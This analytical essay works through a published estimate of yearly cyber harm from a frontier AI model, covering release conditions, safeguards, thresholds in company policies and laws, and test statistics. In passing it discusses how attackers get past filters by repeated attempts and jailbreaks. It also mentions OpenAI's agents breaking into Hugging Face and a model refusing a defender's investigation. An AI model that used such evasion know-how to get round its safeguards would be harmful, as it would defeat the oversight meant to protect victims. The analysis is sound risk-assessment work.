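| AI adds 10% to phishing attempts instead of 20% | $58.3 billion | New |
| Added attempts in AT1 to AT3 succeed at the baseline rates | $55.5 billion | New |
| Existing attackers in AT1 to AT3 also get the AI success rates | $164.4 billion | New |
| Global baseline of $100 billion or $1 trillion | $13.6 billion or $135.8 billion | Published |

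Halving the assumed growth in phishing cuts the total by $9.6 billion, slightly more than halving the range completion rate would. Nobody has measured that growth, whereas the completion rate can be measured again by running the model more times. The total is proportional to the volume assumptions, so doubling every q would double it to $135.8 billion. Anterola and colleagues think their q values may be too low for fully autonomous attacks, because the number of such attacks would no longer depend on the number of criminals.

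The largest increase in the table comes from extending the AI success rates to existing attackers, whom the published calculation leaves at their old rates. The paper's general formula allows this, because it compares all attempts with AI to all attempts without it. For ransomware against larger firms, it gives

55,000 × 0.60 × $4 million − 50,000 × 0.50 × $4 million = $32 billion

instead of $12 billion. The same change across the six pathways of the lowest three tiers adds $96.5 billion and brings the total to $164.4 billion. Extending it to the top two tiers would make no sense, because it would replace the success rates of elite attackers with those of beginners.

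Neither extreme is likely. Established criminals have a strong reason to use a tool that makes them more successful, but some will be slow to adopt it. If half of the existing attempts had the higher rates, the total would be about $116 billion. An analyst who publishes the $67.9 billion figure should therefore say that it assumes no benefit to existing attackers.

The total also rises if 0.084 replaces the baseline success rate, rather than the AI success rate, on both AT3 pathways. The baseline then needs about six times as many attempts, so AI adds about six times as many too. They cause $107 billion in harm, for a total of $157 billion.

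### Exposure factors

All these figures assume public access. For other release conditions, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm in each tier by an exposure factor, which is the AI-enabled harm under that condition divided by the harm under public access.

| Release condition | AT1 | AT2 | AT3 | AT4 | AT5 | AI-enabled harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
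| Public access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The vetted-access total, in billions of dollars, is

0.001 × 26.4 + 0.005 × 23.25 + 0.009 × 18 + 0.045 × 0.24 + 0.09 × 0.01 ≈ 0.32

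Vetted access is also the release condition closest to what happened. Halstead and Righetti report that Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to roughly 150 vetted defender organisations, so the $67.9 billion estimate is for a release that did not happen.

Each factor is meant to combine five quantities:

exposure factor = A × C × T × D + L

A is the attackers' access to the model, and C is how much of its capability they can still use despite the safeguards. T is how much work they can get through, D is the rate at which monitoring fails to detect them, and L is leakage, such as stolen accounts or model weights.

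Anterola and colleagues give values only for A under vetted access, where it rises from 0.01 for amateurs to nearly 1 for states that can pose as legitimate customers. The corresponding exposure factors are 0.001 and 0.09. Ignoring leakage, C × T × D must therefore be about 0.1, so attackers who pass the vetting can do only a tenth of the harm they could do with public access. If monitoring and usage limits had no effect, the vetted-access total would be about $3 billion instead of $0.32 billion.

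The safety-filter factors fall from 0.60 for amateurs to 0.45 for states, which oddly implies that filters work best against the most capable attackers. Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's worm survey generally expected the opposite, because sophisticated attackers could get past the protections. Reversing the order of the five factors changes the total only from $39.3 billion to $33.6 billion, because the calculation attributes so little harm to the top tiers. The order would matter much more in a model where most of the harm came from states.

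There are good reasons to expect more harm from open weights than from public access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of downloadable models: broader access, easier customisation, use on one's own machines, and the developer's inability to withdraw the model or monitor its users. None of these implies a factor of exactly 2. A yearly factor also misses part of the effect of being unable to withdraw the model, because a company can shut down a hosted model after a bad first year, while downloaded copies remain in use.

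Restricting one model may only delay the harm if another company soon publishes the weights of an equally capable one. The same taxonomy paper cites an estimated lag of six months to a year between the best closed and open models. Suppose a company keeps a Mythos-level model under vetted access, and an equivalent open model appears after eight months. The harm from models at that level over the year would then be

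(8 × $0.32 billion + 4 × $135.8 billion) / 12 ≈ $45 billion

Nearly all of the expected harm would come from the open model. The exposure factor for vetted access would still be correct for the first company's model, but it would not describe the total danger from the capability.

### How well safeguards would have to work

Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a reference level, a figure they take from the definition of catastrophic risk in California and New York law. The largest exposure factor that keeps AI-enabled harm below it is

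$1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 0.0147, or about 1.5%

For a limit of $500 million, it is about 0.7%. Filters with an average factor of 0.58 are far too weak to meet either target. Vetted access, at about 0.5%, meets both if the assumed factors are right.

The largest acceptable factor depends on the total. If existing attackers also benefited and the total were $164.4 billion, the largest acceptable factor would be 0.6%, and vetted access would only just qualify even if its average factor stayed the same. With a global baseline of $100 billion and no other changes, the largest acceptable factor would be 7.4%.

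A factor of 1.5% means that safeguards have to prevent 98.5% of the AI-enabled harm, which is different from blocking 98.5% of harmful requests. If a filter blocks 95% of requests and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts at the same request, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. The company can lower this chance by closing the account after the first few attempts, but then an auditor also has to know how easily the attacker can open another account.

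The exposure factors have no source. Anterola and colleagues call them targets for an audit and list measurements that should replace them, but warn that some of the measurements may not be publicly available. The measurements could supply the five quantities as follows.

| Quantity | Measurements that could replace the assumption |
|---|---|
| Access (A) | How often identity checks accept fake applicants or front companies |
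| Remaining capability (C) | Range results with safeguards on and off; success rates of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards |
| Amount of work (T) | How much an attacker can do within usage limits, including with several accounts |
| Missed detection (D) | How much planted misuse the company's monitoring fails to notice |
| Leakage (L) | Rates of account theft and insider misuse; independent tests of the security of the weights |

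Auditors need these figures for each attacker tier. An identity check that stops 99% of amateurs provides little evidence about whether it would stop a state that can set up a real company. Leakage also needs a separate term. The activist GTG-50029 ran a campaign with existing customers' access keys, which better vetting of new customers would not have prevented.

### Defensive use of AI

The $67.9 billion is a gross figure, calculated as if AI gave defenders no benefit. Anterola and colleagues test this assumption by removing part of the AI-enabled harm in the two lowest tiers, where they believe defensive AI is most mature, though they acknowledge that this is their own judgement.

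| Share of AT1 and AT2 harm that defenders prevent | Remaining AI-enabled harm |
|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| 100% | $18.25 billion |

Even complete success in these tiers leaves the total far above $1 billion. But the test applies only to the harm that AI adds, so it can never show that AI reduces harm overall. An AI email filter would also stop some existing phishing. If defensive AI cut losses from all attacks, old and new, by 12%, annual losses would return to $500 billion. A 22% cut in the two lowest tiers alone would have the same effect.

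Experiments conflict on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents attacked and repaired software with vulnerabilities that were not public. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, the repair stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the new code and found a way around the repair. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials.

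*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes competitions in which AI agents attacked their opponents while defending identical systems. Attackers showed no significant advantage when a successful defence meant fixing flaws without taking the service offline. This result is hard to compare with others because a defender's chances depend on what counts as success and on whether the attacker can study each repair. Attackers can read the repairs to open-source software, but they usually can't see a closed product's source code.

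Some arguments from the structure of attacks also favor attackers, and others favor defenders. The October 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that attackers need only one critical flaw, while defenders have to find and fix all of them. In a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, one AI system found 77% of the planted flaws and fixed 61%. However, an attack usually takes several steps, and defenders may notice any of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that critical sectors are slow to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' reliability, a problem that attackers don't have.

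Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. It also cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The editorial argues that defenders have a temporary advantage, partly because attackers had exploited only about 0.2% of disclosed flaws.

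Expected harm depends on how many attacks succeed, not on the share of known flaws that attackers exploit. Even if that share is small, attacks can increase when more flaws are disclosed. *The Time to Close the Cyberattack Door Is Shrinking Fast*, a blog article reposted by The Good Men Project, reports that the number of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. The source is weak, but its figures are consistent, since 18 is about 0.23% of the roughly 7,900 monthly disclosures the article implies for 2026.

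The balance probably also changes over time. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to have the advantage until people install updates, which 90% of users of widely used software could plausibly do within two weeks to three months. Defenders might start to gain 6 to 12 months after a model's release, as versions that developers have checked with AI replace older ones. If AI helped attackers on the two AT3 pathways for only three months, the $18 billion for those pathways would fall to $4.5 billion in the first year.

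Firms that never install updates would not get this relief. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about such "trailing-edge" organisations, which lag behind companies that pay for the best defences. An analyst should therefore use different offsets for a bank and a small firm, even when the attacker has the same model in both cases.

Most of this evidence concerns software flaws, while the offsets of 25%, 50% and 75% apply mainly to phishing and fraud. Repairing a web server faster doesn't protect an employee who believes a fake invoice. The evidence is more relevant to zero-day attacks and to ransomware against larger firms, but Anterola and colleagues apply no offset to those pathways.

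Defensive offsets and exposure factors are not independent either, because the same safeguards can block both attackers and defenders. Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the model refused because of its cyber safeguards. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). An analyst who assumes strict filters should not also assume that every defender gets the model's full help. Vetted access can reduce this conflict by giving selected defenders a less restricted version, but it leaves out small firms that nobody has vetted.

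### From single values to distributions

Anterola and colleagues leave simulating the uncertainty to later work. The omission matters little for public access if the total is anywhere near right, because $67.9 billion is 68 times the reference level. The estimate for vetted access is a third of the reference level, so a simulation could change the answer there.

Suppose an analyst takes $0.32 billion as the median for vetted access and treats three inputs as uncertain. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the global baseline is within a factor of 3 of its assumed value, which is close to the width of the published interval. She allows another factor of 3 for the added volume and a factor of 10 for exposure. The last two ranges are invented, but they are not extravagant for quantities that nobody has measured. If the errors are independent and each follows a lognormal curve, their standard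 deviations on a logarithmic scale are 0.67, 0.67 and 1.40, and they combine to

√(0.67² + 0.67² + 1.40²) ≈ 1.69

| Result for vetted access | Value |
|---|---|
| Median | $0.32 billion |
| 90% range | $0.02 billion to $5.1 billion |
| Chance of exceeding $1 billion | 25% |
| Mean, 0.32 × e^(1.69² / 2) | $1.3 billion |

The median is well below $1 billion, but expected harm is the mean, which is above $1 billion because the high values raise it more than the low values reduce it. With these ranges, vetted access would therefore exceed a limit that it appears to meet comfortably with single values.

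If the $500 billion baseline is double the true figure, it is too high for all ten pathways. Each run of the simulation should therefore draw one value for the global baseline and apply it to every pathway. If it drew a separate value for each pathway, some errors would cancel out and the final range would be too narrow.

The estimate also depends on the shape of the curves. A lognormal curve never reaches zero, so it excludes the possibility that AI adds no successful attacks on a pathway. An analyst could give that possibility its own probability for phishing and email fraud, where The Last Ones provides no evidence. If there were a 20% chance of no effect in the two lowest tiers, and the published values applied otherwise, the mean for public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $58 billion.

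## Setting a threshold from the estimate

A company can't observe the harm a model will do before releasing it, so to keep expected harm below a limit, it needs a test result to act on. AI companies wrote their thresholds before anyone had estimated the harm. Anterola and colleagues describe these thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified. They use their harm estimate to compare the thresholds and also propose a common minimum.

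### Company thresholds as of October 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber capability levels. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to larger-scale attacks by automating either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. This April 2025 version still appears to be in force, but OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

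Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind follows, defines its only cyber level by harm. A model reaches this level if it gives attackers enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", relative to a baseline without generative AI. The definition itself does not quantify "severe".

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold as of July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues. Version 2.2 mentioned the ability to automate sophisticated destructive attacks but left the exact threshold for later, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that Anthropic does sort cyber offences into risk tiers in a separate compliance document.

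| Company and level | Defined by | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Ability | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Ability | None stated |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Expected harm | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | No threshold in its main policy | – |

OpenAI's High level for biological threats compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, but OpenAI chose not to set a baseline for cyber. Without one, an analyst can say whether a model has a given capability but not how much harm the model adds.

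When Google decides whether to release a model, its framework also allows it to consider what other public models can do. The threshold is measured against a world without generative AI, so a model could cross it and Google could still accept the added risk because a competitor's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards.

Amazon's threshold, as Jackson and colleagues reproduce it, would be easier to put into a harm model. It refers to how much a model helps a moderately skilled person discover valuable vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, beyond the help available from other public research or tools. It therefore specifies an actor tier, two steps of an attack chain and a baseline, but not an amount of harm.

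Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High level and Google's level describe roughly the same danger and could share a minimum. They add that a model could reach High without reaching Google's level, since an ability does not always lead to severe additional harm. No other company in their comparison has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. Ability-based definitions can also become outdated. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry report, says that clear thresholds are hard to set because people keep finding new vulnerabilities and fixing old ones.

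### Harm definitions in law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers of the most capable models to address catastrophic risks. Anterola and colleagues define such a risk in both laws as one of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In SB 53, the $1 billion refers to property damage or loss from a single incident. Among cyberattacks, the California definition covers only those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which would exclude many of the attacks in a misuse estimate.

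SB 53 does not set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident. Developers write their own frameworks, and Anterola and colleagues note that the state can penalise a company for violating its own framework but not for failing to meet a shared minimum standard.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, lists cyber offence as a risk that developers of the most capable models have to assess. Under the code, they estimate the probability and severity of harm and define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. The estimates may be qualitative, and the code sets no dollar limit.

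The $1 billion threshold in SB 53 applies to a single incident, while the estimate of expected harm is a yearly total. The $67.9 billion estimate for public access to a Mythos-level model is a sum over about 2.4 million additional successful attacks a year, with an average loss of about $29,000. A million phishing losses of $10,000 would add up to $10 billion without any single incident coming near $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use $1 billion a year only as an order-of-magnitude reference. An estimate above that amount doesn't mean that a model meets the legal definition.

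A calculation that matched the statute would estimate how many additional incidents above $1 billion to expect in a year:

r = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × S₁ − N₀ × P₀ × S₀)

S is the share of successful attacks on a pathway that cause more than $1 billion in damage. The chance of at least one additional incident in a year is 1 − e^(−r).

The published inputs include an average loss for each pathway but no S, so the analyst has to assume how much losses vary. The table uses two assumptions. In one, every loss equals the average for its pathway. In the other, losses follow a lognormal curve with that average and the same spread as the curve fitted to Cyentia's incident data. The table leaves out the two lowest tiers, where victims are mostly too small to lose $1 billion.

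| Pathways | Added successes per year | Added losses above $1 billion, no variation | Added losses above $1 billion, Cyentia spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware and data theft, larger firms | 4,500 | 0 | 1.06 |
| Zero-day attacks | 1.25 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Supply-chain attacks | 0.35 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Critical infrastructure and national-scale attacks | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0006 |
| **Chance of at least one in a year** | | **0.3%** | **67%** |

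The same $67.9 billion estimate is therefore consistent with almost any answer to the statutory question. The 67% is certainly too high, because the same curve would imply about nine such losses a year at larger firms even without AI. A simpler approach uses the relative increase. AI increases successful attacks on larger firms by 12%, so if one billion-dollar loss a year would occur without AI, AI adds 0.12 a year, or about an 11% chance of an additional one. The one-a-year rate is invented, but analysts could estimate the real rate from public records of large incidents.

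Even this calculation covers only part of the definition. An analyst would have to exclude attacks that people supervised and costs that are not property damage or loss, such as spending on better security. She would also need a separate estimate of deaths and serious injuries, because an attack on a hospital could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people while costing far less than $1 billion.

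### Working back from a harm limit to a test score

To derive a capability threshold, an analyst can choose a limit on expected harm and solve for the test score at which the estimate reaches it. With Anterola and colleagues' inputs, harm under public access depends on p, the completion rate on The Last Ones, as follows:

yearly harm ≈ $49.9 billion + $30 billion × p

The first term comes almost entirely from the two lowest tiers, which the cyber-range tests do not cover. This term alone exceeds $1 billion, so the total would exceed a $1 billion limit at any completion rate. Either every model in the calculation is unacceptable under public access, or the lowest tiers need separate tests and a separate limit.

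The analyst could apply the $1 billion limit only to the two pathways that use the cyber-range result, ransomware and data theft against larger firms. The highest acceptable completion rate would then depend on the release condition.

| Release condition | Exposure factor | Highest acceptable completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 1.7% |
| Public access | 1 | 3.3% |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | 6.1% |
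| Vetted access | 0.009 | No limit; harm is $0.27 billion even at 100% |

These rates depend on the assumption that AI adds 10% more attempts. If it added 5%, all of them would double. Even so, a single score isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because one that completes the range in 5% of runs would be acceptable behind filters but not as a download. Ten runs also provide little evidence, since a model exactly at the public-access limit would fail all ten 71% of the time.

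### The one-completion rule

Anterola and colleagues propose a series of thresholds. The lowest is based on full completions of The Last Ones with 100 million tokens per run, not on the dollar estimate. Enhanced safeguards start when the exact lower confidence bound on the completion rate is above zero, with the number of runs fixed in advance.

The confidence bound is supposed to keep the decision from depending on one noisy result, but it doesn't. If a model completes no runs, the lower bound is exactly zero. If it completes one run out of n, the two-sided 95% lower bound is

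1 − 0.975^(1/n)

which is above zero for any number of runs. In ten runs it is 0.0025. The rule therefore means "at least one completion", and a model with a true completion rate of p triggers it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An alternative is to set a minimum rate, such as 5%, and require evidence that the model exceeds it. With 40 runs, five completions are enough to put the one-sided 95% lower bound just above 5%.

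| True completion rate | At least 1 in 10 | At least 1 in 40 | At least 5 in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 33% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 5% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | 37% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

With ten runs, the one-completion rule misses a model with a 10% completion rate about a third of the time and flags a model with a 1% rate in one test out of ten. Requiring five completions in 40 runs separates low rates from high ones much better, but it often misses models with a 10% rate because 40 runs are too few to show reliably that 10% is above 5%. At $85 per run, 40 runs would cost only $3,400, so cost is not a good reason to stop at ten.

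Anterola and colleagues defend the yes-or-no line by arguing that no model before 2026 had completed the range, so the first completion marks a real change in what models can do. They add that a line at zero is harder to dispute than one at 5%, which somebody would have to justify. They also note that OpenAI and AISI had independently identified a meaningful threshold at about the level of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the first models to complete the range.

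The argument about disputes has some force in a negotiation between competing companies, but the number of runs in effect sets a minimum rate too, only less visibly. With ten runs, a model has an even chance of triggering the rule when its true rate is 6.7%. With 40 runs, it has an even chance at 1.7%. Someone still has to justify the number of runs, and a company that prefers a lenient rule will argue for fewer. The token budget has the same effect, so the proposal fixes it too.

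The higher thresholds in the proposal cover autonomous vulnerability discovery and intrusion into hardened targets. AI can already discover vulnerabilities in open-source software, where TitanCA, a system of AI agents, found 203 confirmed zero-days. But the proposed test for this level is CyberGym, which doesn't measure discovery and is nearly saturated.

### The Berkeley proposal

Much of the estimated harm has no suitable test. Jackson and colleagues, at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, identify a similar problem in company thresholds generally. They argue that many thresholds rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios and are only weakly connected to empirical evidence. Company thresholds usually lack a specific threat model, and government thresholds are vague. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative despite the uncertainty, so that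 companies can tell when a model is approaching one.

They recommend Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also used in their cyber study, but put more emphasis on updating the network as evidence arrives. Test results, incident reports and expert judgements are all used as evidence about particular quantities. The network outputs a probability of harm, and a threshold can be a limit on that probability.

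Their example is phishing, the largest single item in the $67.9 billion estimate. They consider how AI makes messages more realistic and personalised, automates the attackers' infrastructure and increases the number of attacks. They also consider how defenders can use AI against phishing. They do not propose a definitive threshold.

A much smaller network with invented numbers shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model gives phishers strong help. If it does, there is a 40% chance that yearly phishing losses rise by more than $10 billion, and otherwise a 5% chance. Before any test, the overall chance is

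0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 15.5%

The model then writes messages that fool most participants in a trial. Suppose 80% of models that give strong help would pass this trial, compared with 20% of the others. Bayes' rule then raises the chance that the model gives strong help from 30% to 63%, and raises the chance of the $10 billion increase to 27%. If the company's limit were 20%, the trial result would push the model above it.

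Better defences can bring the estimate back down. If new email filters halved the chance of a large rise given strong help, from 40% to 20%, the overall chance would fall to about 14%, even though the AI model had not changed. A fixed benchmark score can't account for this. But the company could also get under the limit by making an optimistic assumption about filters, which an outsider would find harder to challenge than a count of completed runs. It could limit this problem by using the network to choose a test score in advance and then acting on that score, as Koessler and colleagues recommend for harm estimates.

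### Acting on an uncertain estimate

When an estimate is a distribution, the company has to decide which feature of it to compare with the limit. Vetted access to a Mythos-level model is a useful example because the estimate is close to $1 billion a year. The first column below repeats the earlier illustrative calculation, in which exposure was uncertain by a factor of 10. The second assumes an audit has narrowed that uncertainty to a factor of 3 without changing the median.

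| Feature of the estimate | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $0.32 billion | $0.32 billion |
| Mean | $1.3 billion | $0.62 billion |
| 95th percentile | $5.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Chance that expected harm exceeds $1 billion | 25% | 16% |

A company that triggers safeguards when the mean exceeds a limit would trigger them before the audit but not after it. This gives the company a reason to pay for the audit, since lower uncertainty alone can bring the mean below the limit. The mean suits someone who regards every dollar of expected loss as equally important, but it depends heavily on the extreme upper end of the distribution, about which analysts know least.

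Triggering safeguards when a high percentile of harm exceeds a limit is equivalent to triggering them when the chance of exceeding that limit is too high. The 95th percentile is above $1 billion exactly when the chance of exceeding $1 billion is more than 5%. With a 5% tolerance, this rule would trigger safeguards both before and after this audit. With a 30% tolerance, it would not trigger them in either case. The rule is less sensitive to guesses about the extremes, but it doesn't account for how bad the worst cases are. If the worst 1% of outcomes became a hundred times worse, the 95th percentile would stay the same.

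None of these figures is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year. A limit on that chance would be closer to SB 53, and setting one requires the loss-exceedance calculation for rare attacks.

The right tolerance depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. A false alarm delays a useful product or denies it to defenders. A miss exposes the public to harm that safeguards would have prevented. Suppose evaluators test 100 models on a cyber range. Eighty have a true completion rate of 5% and are safe enough to release. The other 20 have a true rate of 20% and need safeguards. In case A, a false alarm costs $100 million and a miss costs $5 billion. In case B, a false alarm costs $500 million and a miss costs $1 billion.

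| Completions that trigger safeguards | False alarms | Misses | Total cost, case A | Total cost, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 runs | 32 | 2.1 | $13.9 billion | $18.2 billion |
| 1 in 40 runs | 70 | 0.003 | $7.0 billion | $34.9 billion |
| 3 in 40 runs | 26 | 0.2 | $3.4 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 5 in 40 runs | 4 | 1.5 | $8.0 billion | $3.4 billion |

With 40 runs, a threshold of three completions gives the lowest total loss in case A, and a threshold of five does so in case B. In case A, a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that avoiding 1.4 misses justifies about 22 more false alarms. The one-completion rule with ten runs gives a higher loss in both cases than the three-completion rule with 40 runs, because it produces more misses and more false alarms.

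Perhaps the most practical use of a harm estimate in setting a threshold is to help judge how much harm a miss would cause. The harm from a false alarm needs a separate estimate of what society loses when a company delays or restricts a model.

### Decisions in April and September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, classified it as High, and added deployment safeguards and a vetted-access programme. The system card reported two full completions of The Last Ones in ten runs. The one-completion rule would also have triggered safeguards on that result. A rule requiring the one-sided lower bound to exceed 5% would not have, because the bound for two in ten is 3.7%. AISI later counted three in ten, which gives a bound of 8.7%, so the outcome under this rule would have depended on which count OpenAI used.

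Anthropic had no cyber threshold when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Anterola and colleagues argue that the model met OpenAI's definition of High. They cite evidence that it solved 73% of expert-level CTF tasks, completed a cyber range in six of ten attempts, autonomously discovered one real vulnerability, and produced five novel exploits, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6.

This evidence fits the part of the definition about discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it is weaker on attacks against reasonably hardened targets. CyberScoop reported that the evaluators concluded they "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

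Anterola and colleagues use the two releases to argue for a common threshold, which would have triggered safeguards at both companies. Yet Anthropic, which had no formal threshold, chose the narrower release and limited Mythos Preview to vetted defenders. Because it had no threshold, though, it could also have released the model widely without breaking its own policy.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. The company designated the model Critical on September 1, less than four weeks after the August 7 warning.

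The evidence it published included a perfect score on ExploitBench, further exploits for recently disclosed flaws, and expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. These results are close to the definition of Critical, which requires successful exploits against many hardened systems. Irregular found that Astra failed against fully hardened targets, so there is some room for disagreement about whether the evidence meets that definition.

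"Cannot rule out" is a much stricter standard than the one-completion rule because it depends on the highest completion rate consistent with the evidence, not the lowest. After ten failed runs on a range, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the completion rate is still 26%, so a company that had to rule out a 5% rate would need safeguards for a model that had never completed the range. It could avoid them only if the model failed at least 59 runs in a row. This standard gives a company a reason to test more, whereas the one-completion rule gives it a reason to test as little as allowed, since every additional run is another chance for the model to trigger safeguards.

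Google took a similar approach with its newest model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, concludes that the company cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the cyber threshold. That threshold refers to expected harm, but the quoted passage gives no estimate of that harm. Thezvi observes that companies increasingly run a variety of tests and then make an overall judgement, which works only if the people in charge take safety seriously.

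OpenAI has also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as Critical. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI reported that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Only vetted customers can use the model. An analyst could use the exploit count to raise the estimated chance that one step of an attack succeeds, but would also need to know how many attackers could get past the vetting.

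None of the evidence cited for these decisions is an estimate of yearly harm, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have published such an estimate for any of the models. Anterola and colleagues published an outside estimate for Mythos Preview in July, about three months after Anthropic decided how to release the model.
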